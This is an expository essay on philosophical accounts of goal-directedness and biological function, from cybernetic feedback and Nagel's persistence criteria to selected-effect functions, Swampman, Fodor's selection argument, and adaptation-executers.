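| 50 | 19 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 60 | 19.5 | 0.5 | +0.25 |

Just after the reading at 20 minutes, somebody briefly opens a window, and the room drops to 16 degrees instead of reaching 19.5. The thermostat registers only an error of 4 degrees, not the open window, and goes through the same steps as before.

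Whether the room settles at its target depends on the size of the correction. If the correction is *k* times the error, each new error is 1 − *k* times the last one. When *k* is one half, the error halves each time. When *k* is between 1 and 2, the room overshoots by less each time, and when *k* is above 2, by more. For example, if *k* is 2.5 and the target is 20, a room at 19 goes to 21.5, then to 17.75, then to about 23.4, even though every correction is in the right direction.

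Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that swings past its target in wider and wider arcs and finally misses it. They compare it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. Such a patient shows no obvious trouble at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. Treating the hand and the machine as cases of the same thing led them to suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control this sort of feedback.

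### Taylor's reply

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) argues that the definitions are far too loose. Under these definitions, a perfectly still object "behaves" as long as other things move around it, so a rock in a stream would count as behaving. Taylor also objects to the description of the final condition as a "correlation" with another object or event. The original wording never defines "correlation", and in ordinary use two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. A boulder that rolls down a hill and stops against a tree has reached a definite relation to the tree, so it would have reached a final condition in this sense.

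One could reply that the boulder's behaviour isn't active because the boulder doesn't supply the energy, but this makes purpose depend on the source of the energy, which seems to be the wrong test. Rosenblueth and colleagues class a bird's soaring flight as passive because the energy stays outside the bird, in the air. By that test, a vulture gliding down to a carcass would have no purpose in doing so, but it would have one if it flapped its wings.

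In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with some irritation that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper and had offered no account of his own. Taylor then gave one, a version of the mental view based on desire and belief. He used "belief" broadly enough to cover a man whose chair collapses under him and who had never thought about the chair.

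He also suspected that nobody can identify the goal of a lifeless thing without tacitly bringing in some human purpose. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, repeats a relevant example from Rosenblueth and Wiener, in which an engineer builds a weapon that homes in on innocent people, contrary to her intentions. If the weapon is directed at them, its goal can't simply be her purpose. That seems right about designers, but an onlooker's interests might still determine which of the weapon's effects to call its goal.

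After Taylor's criticism, Falk's *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution* defended feedback as the right analysis of purpose, but denied that evolution is a negative feedback system or has any purpose. So natural selection may have no goals even under a definition that gives them to thermostats.

### Many routes and one end

The theorist Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to define goal-directedness by a pattern of behaviour, without tying it to one mechanism. A system shows *plasticity* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It shows *persistence* if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome, at least within some range.

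Nagel's example was the water content of blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. The muscles release water into the blood faster if the level falls well below that, and the kidneys remove water faster if it rises well above. The level is constant only because the body keeps acting on it. This need not involve a single feedback loop. Garson cites the philosopher David Hull, who noted that if the kidneys fail to remove excess water, sweating may do it instead, although no single loop obviously governs both.

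A marble in a bowl has plasticity and persistence too. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side, and if someone flicks it away it rolls back. To exclude it, Nagel followed Sommerhoff in adding an *independence condition*, which requires that, within limits, any value of one variable governing the system be compatible with any simultaneous value of the others. The marble fails this condition because its position on the slope fixes the force that pushes it back. The governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines meets it. As the engine speeds up, the governor's weighted arms spread and reduce the flow of steam. But when the governor is disconnected, the engine can run at any speed with the arms at any spread, so no law of nature links the two.

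Bedau asked which variables have to be independent, and found a problem with every answer. If any two will do, a pendulum on a rubber band counts as goal-directed, because the air temperature changes the band's length and can't be worked out from gravity. If there must be two independent restoring forces, as with the kidneys and the muscles, a steel pendulum hung over a magnet also counts. Requiring the two forces to work together excludes that pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, since each responds only to the water in the blood. Goal-directedness can't require the disturbances to be independent of the corrections either, because in a working thermostat the corrections match the disturbances.

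Nagel's final version allows any dependence that the system itself creates. The governor makes the steam supply depend on the engine's speed, but only while it is connected. Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble in the bowl. If someone smashes the bowl, nothing pushes the marble back, so the bowl was creating the balance.

This reply seems too quick. Unhitching the governor removes only the link between measuring the engine's speed and correcting it. The engine still runs, and the governor's arms can still spread. The marble and the bowl have no such link to cut, because the slope pushes the marble back without anything measuring its position. Requiring a separate signal that carries the error is therefore a principled way to exclude the marble, and Rosenblueth and colleagues originally required more or less this. But some processes reach their ends very reliably although nothing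 in them obviously measures an error, and parts of a tadpole's growth may be among them.

Nagel refused to say that the marble has a goal, because the word would then apply to "well nigh all processes" and there would be no point in using it. Bedau adds that we would also assign the wrong goals to broken things. A thermostat with a jammed switch might hold a room at 12 degrees against all disturbances, and we would have to say that 12 degrees was its goal. Some have tried to exclude the marble by making goals depend on human interest, since nobody cares where it ends up. But caring about a marble doesn't give it a goal, and undiscovered animals presumably have goals that nobody cares about.

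Nagel left open whether the distinction now drawn between goal-directed and other processes always has an objective basis. In a 1961 passage that Suppes (2012) quotes at length in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, he recalls that people before Newton thought falling bodies and rising smoke were goal-directed, and stopped thinking so when they understood the physics better.

### Which goal?

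Even if philosophers agreed on which systems have goals, they would still have to say what each system's goal is. The thermostat in the table shows why this is difficult. If the room loses one degree through its walls between readings, the unit has to add one degree each time to keep the temperature steady. It adds one degree only when the room is two degrees below the dial setting, so the room settles at 18. An observer who opened and closed windows all day would find that the room always returned to 18, by many routes and despite every disturbance. By the tests of plasticity and persistence, 18 is the goal, although the dial is set to 20.

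A more careful observer could find the 20. On a colder day the room might lose two degrees between readings and settle at 16, and on a mild one it would settle closer to 20. If the observer also recorded the unit's output, he would see that it does nothing at exactly 20. So more evidence about behaviour helps, provided it covers enough different conditions.

Animals that pursue things are harder cases for defining goals by behaviour. Scheffler described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing comes. Its posture would suit waiting for a bird as well as waiting for a mouse. Nor is it enough that the cat would chase a mouse if one came out. As Tugby explains, Scheffler's answer was that the cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, and it isn't crouching there for cream. A hawk that regularly wounds its prey without killing it raises the same problem, since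 everything it does, and would do, suggests that it is trying to wound.

Tugby compares this with a problem about electricity. It seems natural to define a wire as live if a current would flow through any conductor that touched it. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device that cuts the power the moment a conductor makes contact. The wire is live until then, although no current would flow. Being live is therefore a condition of the wire that usually, but not always, shows in what would happen, and nobody concludes from the example that wires are never live. The hawk and the cat are likewise a problem for defining a goal by what a thing does or would do, but they don't show that only minds have goals.

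Okasha concludes that behaviour leaves a system's goal badly underdetermined and that we should look inside the system instead. Garson thinks critics have exaggerated the problem. He argues that anyone who knows a little physiology can see that the goal is 90 per cent water, without having to stipulate it. Garson seems right about regulated quantities, because a physiologist can push the level up or down and see where it returns, much as an experimenter with a lamp could tell that plankton were following the light and not the depth. But there is no equally simple test for identifying the goal of a cat that is waiting.

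Okasha also objects that people often drop their goals. Jackie gets up to get a drink, the phone rings, and by the time she hangs up she has forgotten about the drink. Getting it was her goal when she stood up, though she neither persisted nor tried another route. If we still count people's actions as goal-directed in such cases, Okasha argues, it must be because of what went on in their heads.

The 1943 definition also has difficulty with goals that don't exist, such as the salmon's dried-up stream, because it relies on signals from the goal and a missing stream sends none. Fred Adams's appeal to the thermostat's dial solves this problem only because the dial is part of the device, so his account no longer defines goals by outward behaviour alone.

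### Direction from outside

The biologist Daniel McShea looked for the source of direction outside the thing being directed, in an account he later developed with the philosopher Gunnar Babcock. A bacterium swims towards food because it is in a region where the food gets more concentrated in one direction. If something knocks it off course, it is still in that region, so it can follow the rising concentration again. McShea and Babcock call a large structure of this sort a *field*, which may consist of chemicals, light, heat or sound. On their account, a thing is goal-directed when a field that envelops it directs it. This explains why plasticity and persistence go together, because the field is still there wherever the thing strays. It also explains the thing's direction by something that exists at the time.

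The missile in the heat of an engine and the plant in sunlight both fit this account well. So, it seems, does the marble, since the bowl and the earth's gravity surround it. This is less of a problem if goal-directedness comes in degrees, because the marble can then have very little of it and the missile a lot. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, warn that people like to sort things into two categories even when they gain little by it, and much of the argument over Nagel's extra condition may be an example. But anyone who says that the marble has only a little goal-directedness needs a way to measure it.

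A more serious difficulty is that a field doesn't determine what anything in it will do. When a lamp goes on in a dark kitchen, a moth flies towards it and a cockroach runs away. They are in the same light, so the difference between their goals must come from inside them. Jackie is a harder case, because nothing in the house surrounds her and steers her to the fridge. McShea answers that a want is itself a larger state, which contains and directs particular thoughts and movements. This keeps the general idea, but the field is now in Jackie's brain, and someone who thinks goals are mental could agree with nearly all of it.

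### Keeping oneself going

Another repair starts from the fact that living things have to keep rebuilding themselves. A cell's membrane holds its enzymes together, the enzymes make the materials that renew the membrane, and neither would last long without the other. Matteo Mossio, Leonardo Bich and others have built the organisational account on facts like this. As López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) summarise it in *A Matter of Time*, a part has a function in so far as its activity helps to maintain the organisation that makes this activity possible. On this account, an organism's goals are the conditions it must maintain to keep existing, such as having enough water in its blood.

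The organisational account rules out the marble, which lasts just as well on the rim of the bowl as at the bottom. A thermostat isn't harmed by a cold room either, and a person set its dial. The account also explains what is wrong with a diseased kidney that holds the blood steadily at a fatal level, because the kidney is killing the animal. Bedau wanted to explain this by what is good for the animal. The organisational account appeals instead to what keeps the animal alive, which a physiologist can investigate.

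A candle flame is a harder case. Its heat melts the wax and turns it to vapour, and the vapour feeds the flame, so the flame maintains a condition of its own existence. Mossio and his collaborators answer that a living system must produce several different structures that depend on one another, which a flame doesn't do. The difference is real, but requiring it adds a condition that happens to exclude an unwelcome case, which is the kind of move Nagel's critics objected to in his account.

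Goals whose pursuit kills the organism are also hard to explain on this account. Pacific salmon swim home, spawn and die. Defenders can reasonably reply that the salmon's organisation continues through their offspring. That reply doesn't cover a hunger striker, who knows she needs food to live but has a goal that matters more to her. The account may be right about how goals came to exist, but not every goal is a form of self-maintenance.

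### Restoring and anticipating

*A Matter of Time* (June 2026) accepts that a system can have goals without a mind but denies that having goals makes it an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish several properties that biologists tend to conflate. An organism has *autonomy* if it keeps regenerating the structures it depends on. It is *goal-directed* if it tends to maintain or restore a state in which it can survive. It has *agency* only if something in its own organisation lets it adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in light of possible futures. Beyond agency, they describe *open-endedness*, the capacity to change the terms on which it survives.

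They require more than stability of agents because flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells all show stable or recurrent behaviour. If being an agent took only a state that an observer could call preferred, they argue, the word would no longer distinguish standards that a system generates for itself from those that a user or an onlooker supplies. They don't present the four conditions as successive levels, and they expect exceptions. A missile that predicts an aircraft's path seems to be one. It anticipates very well, but nothing it does keeps it in existence, and it destroys itself when it works as intended.

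This is surprisingly close to the strict view that goals require forecasting. Someone who holds that view could accept most of what López-Díaz and Gershenson say about agents, and would object mainly to their calling everything below that level "goal-directed". That dispute does seem to be about words. In 1943, Rosenblueth and colleagues drew a line in nearly the same place, between an amoeba that follows its target and a cat that runs to where its prey will be, but they considered both purposeful.

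What counts as anticipation is less clear. An oak prepares to drop its leaves as the days get shorter, well before the hard frosts. It responds only to present conditions and need not compare a future with leaves to a future without them. The timing suits the coming winter because past winters killed or weakened the trees that kept their leaves too long. If that is enough for anticipation, an organism can anticipate without making any forecast.

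## What it means to say that a trait is for something

Oaks drop their leaves before the hard frosts because of an effect that dropping them had in the past. On the leading account of functions, a history like this is enough for a trait to be *for* something.

### Hearts, cracks and copies

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but they are there because they pump. Doctors now save lives by listening to the noise, but that doesn't explain why hearts are there, since animals had them long before anyone listened. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions: Consensus Without Unity*, credits Wright with reorienting the debate.

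Christopher Boorse soon gave a counterexample to the proposal. Suppose that gas leaks from a cracked hose in a laboratory and knocks out the only person who could mend it. The crack remains because it lets out gas, but nobody would say that the crack is *for* letting out gas.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander closed this gap by requiring a history of copying. In *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), Neander defines a trait's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it, and the account takes its name from that title. For living things, it says roughly that a trait T is for an effect E if:

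1. T did E in the organism's ancestors.
2. Doing E helped those ancestors to survive and reproduce.
3. Offspring inherit T, so the organism has T partly because T did E in its ancestors.

More briefly, T is for E if T exists now because past instances of T did E. The crack isn't for letting out gas, because it isn't a copy of earlier cracks that did.

A swallow's wings are literally for flying because earlier swallows' wings carried them through the air, flying helped them feed and breed, and their descendants inherited the genes for wings. None of these three conditions involves a mind. Nor does a future flight have to cause anything, because the flights that explain the wings are in the past. Even a chick that died in the nest had wings for flying, although it never flew.

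The account also explains malfunction. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, points out that a diseased heart may be unable to pump but is still for pumping, just as a broken can opener is still for opening cans. This is hard to explain if a thing's function depends only on what it can do now.

Millikan adds that a new thing can take its function from whatever produced it. When a chameleon's skin takes on a pattern that no chameleon has had before, the pattern has no history of hiding chameleons. But the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching the skin to the background, so the pattern is for matching this particular background. Millikan extends the rule to tools, words and deliberate actions, and it would cover the heat sensor in the first heat-seeking missile. The engineer's intention still gives the sensor its function, but on Millikan's view the capacity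 to form intentions also has a function, which came from selection.

The plant's bending mechanism is for catching light. Water's downhill flow isn't for anything, because earlier water didn't make copies of itself by flowing downhill. Although natural selection produces functions, it doesn't have one itself, because it isn't a copy of earlier processes that spread by making well-adapted animals.

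A standard objection is that the meaning of "function" can't involve natural selection, because William Harvey discovered what the heart is for in the seventeenth century, before anyone knew about selection. Millikan replies that she isn't describing what people have in mind when they use the word. Water was H₂O for thousands of years before the people who talked about it knew that. Neander wanted to defend the account as conceptual analysis, so she and Millikan disagreed about what sort of definition it is but agreed on nearly all of its content.

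### Whether there has to have been a rival

The three conditions don't require that T ever outcompeted an alternative. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, calls this the weak version of the theory. The strong version adds that at some point T varied within a shared environment, and that organisms with T did better than the others because T did E.

The two versions differ over a trait that never had a competitor. Suppose that some chemical step in making sperm is indispensable, and that by chance no mutation ever produced an alternative. The step has helped every ancestor to reproduce, but selection never favoured it over anything else. On the strong version it has no function, which is hard to believe, and Buller prefers the weak one. The disagreement matters for real organisms too. Field studies have found selection on many traits of bodily form but on strikingly few physiological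 traits and almost no biochemical ones, probably because those vary less.

Both versions require the trait to have helped the *organism*. Some fruit flies carry a gene called the segregation distorter. In a male with one copy, the gene disables sperm that don't carry it, and ends up in 95 to 99 per cent of the working sperm. Males with two copies are sterile or die young. The gene is common because of what it does to sperm, so a careless reading of the formula would imply that the gene is for disabling sperm. Biologists don't talk that way, and requiring the trait to help the organism matches their usage. But the gene's history differs from the kind that gives wings their function only in what benefits, so this requirement may reflect what biologists find natural to say more than any difference in how selection works.

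### What a part contributes

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, thought that this approach answers the wrong question. On his causal-role account, functions explain how a system does something, not why its parts are there. A part's function in a system is to do F, relative to an explanation of some capacity of the system, if the part can do F and the explanation correctly appeals to that ability.

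Cummins uses the example of an assembly line. The line can produce a car because each worker does a simpler task and the tasks happen in the right order. A worker may also whistle, but whistling isn't his function on the line, because it doesn't help explain how the car gets made. Similarly, pumping is the heart's function relative to an explanation of how the body moves food, oxygen and waste around.

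Cummins also argued that selection cannot explain why an organism has a given part. An organism has the part because its genes specify it, and mutations change genes whether or not the changes are useful. Selection can eliminate bad designs but cannot alter them. His example was the contractile vacuole, a small chamber that single-celled organisms in fresh water use to pump out excess water. Some of their relatives in the sea have the same chamber, even though they tend to lose water, and Cummins thought the explanation for its presence must be the same in both.

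But removing some designs can make others far more likely to arise, even though selection doesn't alter any animal's genes. Suppose that a useful structure needs two mutations, that each occurs in one birth in a million, and that a million animals are born in each generation. While only ten of them carry the first mutation, the second will join it about once in 100,000 generations. If the first is useful and spreads to the whole population, the second will join it about once in every generation. A wing takes many more than two steps. As for the chamber, if the marine species inherited it from freshwater ancestors, it is there because it once pumped out excess water, whatever it does now.

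A different weakness of Cummins's account is that it implies that functions are nearly everywhere. For example, making rain is arguably the function of clouds in the water cycle, because it helps to explain how the cycle keeps the soil moist. Millikan accepts this but says that clouds have no purpose. She distinguishes what a thing *functions as* from what its function *is*. A rock can function as a paperweight even though holding down paper is not its function. Cummins tried to limit the number of functions by saying that it is appropriate to speak of them only where simple parts combine in a complicated way to do something very different from what each does alone, though he admitted that this is a matter of degree.

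The two accounts usually agree, and where they differ, they often explain different things. Cummins is right that a biologist explaining how pigeons fly would still say that the wings' function is to keep them in the air, even if pigeons no longer gained anything by flying. But the biologist could say the same of a pigeon assembled in a laboratory, and only the historical account explains why wings exist. Buller shows that the historical account also needs Cummins's, because biologists can't find out which effect of a trait helped the ancestors without working out how the ancestors' parts contributed to survival and reproduction.

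### A man with no past

The two accounts disagree about Swampman, an imaginary creature physically identical to the philosopher Donald Davidson, created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman walks home and answers questions thoughtfully. On Cummins's account his heart has the function of pumping blood, but on the selected-effect account it has no function, because it descends from no earlier hearts. If it stopped beating, the selected-effect account would not count that as a malfunction.

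Many people take this to refute the historical account, but Millikan accepts the result. She compares Swampman's heart to fool's gold, which looks like gold even to people who know what the word means. Litmus paper turns red in acid, but turning litmus red isn't what acidity is. Likewise, complicated, well-fitted parts are an excellent sign of a history of selection, and in the real world nothing that complex has ever lacked one. But in her view, having a purpose consists in having that history.

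She and Neander also replied more generally that scientists group things together so that what they learn about one will hold for the others, which works only if the members are alike for a reason. Human hearts are alike because of shared ancestry, whereas Swampman's heart is like them because a philosopher stipulated it.

Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, accepts this reply but thinks Swampman can still help us find out which facts an explanation relies on. He draws an analogy with a student who thinks quantum mechanics requires conscious observers. A teacher can ask her to imagine a physics laboratory in a universe without consciousness. The experiments there would come out the same, and the usual explanations would work just as well. Although no such universe exists, imagining it shows that the explanations don't depend on consciousness.

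Richmond's subject is mental representation, but the same method works well on hearts. Swampman has no evolutionary history, yet a physiologist's explanation of how blood gets round his body is as good as it would be if he had one. An evolutionary biologist's explanation of why he has a heart is false, because he has one on account of the lightning. So we need history to answer the question of why he has a heart, but not the question of how it moves his blood. "What is it for?" can express either question, which is probably why people's reactions to Swampman vary so much.

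If Swampman goes to the kitchen for a drink, he seems to want one just as Jackie does. Anyone who defines goals by forecasting will say that he has a goal from his first minute, while someone who explains representations by their evolved functions has to say that he doesn't want anything yet. That is much harder to accept than the claim about his heart, and it counts against extending the historical account from the functions of parts to the goals of whole agents.

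### Heavy coats and warm coats

The selected-effect account uses a trait's history to pick out which of its many effects the trait is for. A polar bear's warm coat is also heavy. If the bears with warm coats were the same bears as those with heavy coats, both groups had the same number of cubs. The account therefore needs something besides the number of cubs to explain why the coat is for warmth and not for weight.

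The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that when two traits always occur together, nature cannot select for one and not the other, because only a mind can do that. He developed the argument with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). It relies on the idea that "selected for" seems to behave like "wanted". Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta and did not want to marry his mother, although they were the same woman, because wanting something depends on how one thinks of it. Likewise, a breeder can select dogs for soft coats and not for floppy ears, even if every soft-coated dog has floppy ears, because she has softness in mind.

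According to *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008), Fodor thought this meant either that selection involves an agent who consciously chooses or that there are laws about which traits make organisms fitter. Nobody in the debate believed in the agent. Fodor denied that there are such laws, because whether a trait helps depends on everything else about the animal and its surroundings. For example, a coat that saves a bear in the Arctic would kill it in Borneo. He concluded that natural selection cannot explain why organisms have the traits they have. If he was right, then on the historical account, only what breeders and engineers produce would have functions.

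Elliott Sober had already provided the basis for a reply in 1984, using the example of a child's toy. Balls of several sizes sit in a closed tube divided by screens, each with smaller holes than the one above. When someone shakes the tube, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. All of the smallest balls are green, and no others are. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small, because their size lets them through the holes. This is a fact about causes, and it holds even though the toy, like the Arctic, has no mind.

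The same goes for the bears. The warmth of their coats kept them alive, while the weight was at best a nuisance. A light coat that was equally warm would have served them as well or better, and a heavy coat that let the heat out would have killed them. This is true even if no such bears ever existed. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, rejects the claim that selection cannot favour only one of two perfectly correlated traits, which he identifies as the start of Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's argument. Ned Block and Philip Kitcher replied similarly in the *Boston Review* in 2010 that traits which always occur together can still differ in what they cause. For example, even if every smoker had yellow fingers, the smoke would cause cancer, not the stains.

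This reply seems right, and it answers the claim that only a mind could make the difference, but it doesn't make every function precise. The coat keeps in heat, which saves energy, which leaves more fat for raising cubs. Causation rules out the coat's weight as a function, but it doesn't single out one of these effects as *the* function. Okasha says that the choice among them is partly a matter of convention.

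Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini protested that critics had misread them. In a reply to Okasha's review of their book, quoted on the blog Why Evolution Is True in 2010, they denied holding the view he attributed to them. The philosophy blog Leiter Reports, discussing a recorded debate between Fodor and Sober, also concluded that Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini weren't denying the difference between traits that selection favours and traits that merely come along with them. On that reading, their complaint is that evolutionary theory has no general laws for telling the two kinds of trait apart, so biologists have to find out case by case. Sober answers that the theory does have general models, which describe what will happen *if* fitnesses have particular values, and that many of these models are mathematical truths.

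Whoever is right about laws, the revised complaint is a much weaker objection to claims about functions. A fire investigator can establish that a candle burned down a house without any law about candles and houses. Similarly, a biologist needs only one true causal history to say that an animal's coat is for warmth.

### Teleonomy and the genetic program

Antlers and coats have functions but no goals. Mid-century biologists also wanted a respectable way to say that a swallow's migration or an embryo's growth is directed at a goal. Colin Pittendrigh coined the word "teleonomy" for this goal-directedness, and Ernst Mayr developed a detailed theory of it.

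On Mayr's theory, as Okasha presents it, a process is teleonomic if it meets two conditions. First, it has an endpoint and stops when it reaches it. Second, a program that evolved by natural selection guides it, and the program's instructions encode the goal. A bacterium's swimming, for example, has the goal of reaching water with more oxygen. The program exists before the process starts, so the goal doesn't have to cause the process from the future. A program can be "closed", with everything fixed in the genes, or "open" to what the animal learns. Mayr thought that the essential part of such a process is the mechanism that starts it, and that feedback only makes the process more accurate.

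Ernest Nagel objected that this includes too much. The knee-jerk reflex also runs on an inherited program, but few people would say that it has a goal. He also objected that nobody can see the program, so our judgements about goals must rest on something else. Okasha rightly dismisses this second objection, because it confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people can tell that it is.

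Genetics raises a more serious problem. Mayr pictured DNA as a program, a stored set of instructions that starts and steers development. Developmental biologists have since found that cells switch genes on and off in response to conditions, many of them outside the organism. In many turtles, for example, nest temperature determines whether an egg becomes male or female. A defender of Mayr could say that the program contains the instruction "if warm, become female", but a program that included whatever the organism would do in every environment would only redescribe its behaviour without explaining it. Okasha concludes that the genetic program is at best a metaphor, and prefers the idea of an inner representation of the goal.

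### When goal and function separate

Even if an organism contains something that fixes its goal, the goal need not be what selection rewarded. Wright's example was plankton that follow the light up and down each day. He thought the function of this movement was to keep their oxygen supply constant, since oxygen varies with sunlight. Okasha points out that oxygen is unlikely to be the reason, and that avoiding predators is the leading explanation.

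Wright also claimed that a function can be a later consequence of the goal. Okasha finds this less clear. If a behaviour achieves a goal and the goal brings about a benefit, then reaching the goal was itself useful to the ancestors, so it is as good a candidate for the function as the benefit is. This creates some difficulty for his own version of the plankton example. If fish hunt by sight, staying in dim water may be what keeps the plankton safe. The light level would then be a cause of the benefit and not just a sign of it, and either staying in dim water or staying safe could be called the function.

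Newly hatched sea turtles are a clearer example. They crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a natural beach is over the water. Brightness itself doesn't benefit a turtle, but it used to be a reliable sign of the sea. If there is a hotel behind the beach, the hatchlings crawl inland towards its lights. If we judge their goal by what they follow, it is brightness, but the function of the crawl is to reach the sea.

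### How past results imitate foresight

The hatchlings show both how well and how badly a pseudoconsequentialist can do without forecasts. Arbital accepts as roughly true the statement that a spider builds its web because it will trap food. The future tense is wrong, strictly speaking, but the statement works because of a sequence like this:

1. Spiders in an ancestral population build slightly different webs, and their offspring inherit some of the differences.
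2. Some webs catch more insects, and the spiders that build them leave more offspring.
3. After many generations, nearly all the spiders build webs of that sort.
4. Insects still fly much as they did before.
5. So a web that a spider builds tonight will probably catch something tomorrow.

An engineer designing a net would have to predict where the insects will go, but here the stability in step 4 takes the place of prediction. Learning can work the same way within one lifetime. A program that learns the video game Pong by trial and error may have no model of what happens if it moves the paddle. It repeats the moves that won before, and since the game doesn't change, it wins again. The rats that kept pressing a lever for food they had come to dislike were probably doing something similar.

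The difference between natural selection and forecasting appears when the environment changes. For nearly all of human history, sex reliably led to children. Once people have contraception, a planner who cared only about descendants would change the plan at once. Natural selection can respond only after some people have left more descendants under the new conditions, perhaps because they inherited a stronger desire to have children. Until then, everyone carries genes that spread under the old conditions.

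In *An Alien God*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of taste. An engineer would have built taste buds that check what the body lacks, so that lettuce would taste delicious to someone who had eaten too many cheeseburgers. But calories were scarce for our ancestors, so genes for liking calories spread.

A forecaster can accept a loss now for a gain later, but selection can't favour a change for what it will make possible in a hundred generations, even in a stable environment. The human retina, for example, has its light-sensitive cells at the back, behind the nerves that carry their signals, and this gives each eye a blind spot. Some other animals have the light-sensitive cells in front. An engineer could turn the cells round and reroute the nerves in a single redesign. Mutations would have to do it piecemeal, and an animal with the cells turned but the nerves not yet moved would be blind.

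### Anger and toasters

The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides concluded that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers", a line quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*. Selection leaves an animal with responses that worked on average for its ancestors, and the animal carries them out. Selection can't adjust those responses to serve the animal's fitness in each particular situation.

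Yudkowsky applied the phrase to emotions in *Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. People get angry because ancestors who got angry had more children. But someone who loses his temper with a man who has punched him on the nose isn't secretly trying to have children. His ancestors' reproductive success explains why he has the brain circuits for anger, while his present aim, which is more likely to be hitting the man back, is a state of those circuits. Yudkowsky distinguishes the two causes by what they are made of, which is ancestors for the first and neurons for the second.

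He uses a toaster as a comparison. Its designer intended it to make toast, but nothing in the toaster corresponds to that intention, so it doesn't change shape when someone tries to force in a whole loaf. It is easier to get confused about people, because selection shaped the brain and the brain also has purposes of its own. People start with "the evolutionary purpose of anger is to increase fitness", shorten it to "the purpose of anger is reproduction", and then treat that as a claim about what the angry man wants. Yet nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness until the twentieth century.

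A chess program merely executes instructions, yet we say that it tries to win. Its instructions include predicting positions and scoring them by how likely they are to lead to a win, so something inside it tracks winning, and its moves change when the scores change. One could argue by analogy that organisms maximise fitness by executing their adaptations, but nothing in a honeybee keeps a running estimate of its fitness, and a couple who use a condom can want sex and not want children without any sense of contradiction. Tooby and Cosmides' phrase means that organisms don't maximise fitness as an aim or a procedure. Whether selection nevertheless brings them to the highest fitness available, so that they maximise it as a result, is a separate question.

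People use forecasts to satisfy wants that evolved through natural selection, which does not forecast. Jackie likes sweet things because sugar kept her ancestors alive. She considers what is in the fridge and takes a diet cola, which has no sugar in it. She gets what she wanted, but her taste for sweetness has not done what it is for, which is to get her to consume sugar.

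## Speaking of genes and organisms as if they had aims

Biologists often explain an animal's behaviour by what it wants or knows. Okasha gives the example of worker honeybees, which sometimes lay eggs that other workers eat. A biologist may say that the workers eat them because they want the queen's sons reared instead. Biologists also say that female rats kill malformed pups because they know the pups won't survive and don't want to waste resources on them. People who talk this way are using shorthand for a claim about natural selection, and don't think that bees actually have opinions about whose sons are reared.

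### Two translations

Translating the sentence about bees takes some arithmetic. Honeybee workers don't mate, but they can have sons, because unfertilised eggs develop into males. Suppose one worker carries a rare gene variant. The chance that she got it from the queen is 1/2, and if she did, each of the queen's sons has a 1/2 chance of getting it too, so the probability that a given son of the queen carries it is 1/4. For another worker's son, the probability is 3/8 if the two workers have the same father and 1/8 if they don't. Queens mate with many males. If ten males father equal shares of the workers, the average for other workers' sons is 0.1 × 3/8 + 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.15, which is less than 1/4.

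The full translation is that some workers in past colonies carried variants that made them more likely to eat eggs laid by other workers. Their colonies reared more of the queen's sons and fewer of the workers' sons. The queen's sons were more likely to carry the same variants, so the variants became more common, and today's workers inherit them. The biologist Francis Ratnieks set out this reasoning in 1988. It depends on queens mating with several males, which the short version leaves out. If queens mated only once, other workers' sons would carry the variant with probability 3/8, and relatedness would favour sparing those workers' eggs.

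Biologists also call genes selfish, a usage that Richard Dawkins made famous in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) and that also needs translating. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal raiding the hive usually dies. In Dawkins's terms, the bee is altruistic, but a gene that makes her sting is selfish. This means that variants making workers sting became more common than the alternatives because colonies with such workers raised more young queens and males, many of which carried copies of those variants. Calling a variant "selfish" means only that it spread because of its effect on the number of its own copies.

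In that sense, every gene that selection has favoured is selfish. But biologists also use the word more narrowly, for genes such as the segregation distorter, which spread even though they harm the animals that carry them. A reader who mistakes the broad sense for the narrow one will wrongly conclude that all genes harm their carriers.

### Midgley and Dawkins

In *Gene-Juggling* (1979), the philosopher Mary Midgley attacked Dawkins's language. She wrote that genes can no more be selfish than atoms can be jealous, and she thought the metaphor brought with it a bleak and unsupported view of human motives.

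Dawkins replied in 1981 that he had defined "selfish" by its effects. On his definition, a thing behaves selfishly if it improves its own chances of survival at the expense of another's, whatever it feels, if anything. In a passage that a reader quotes in a comment on the blog post *A new paper attacking the idea of "purpose, agency, and goals"* (2025), he says he would have to be very careful about calling an elephant selfish, since elephants may well have feelings like ours. He had expected not to be misunderstood about genes, because he thought nobody could sensibly believe that they have such feelings.

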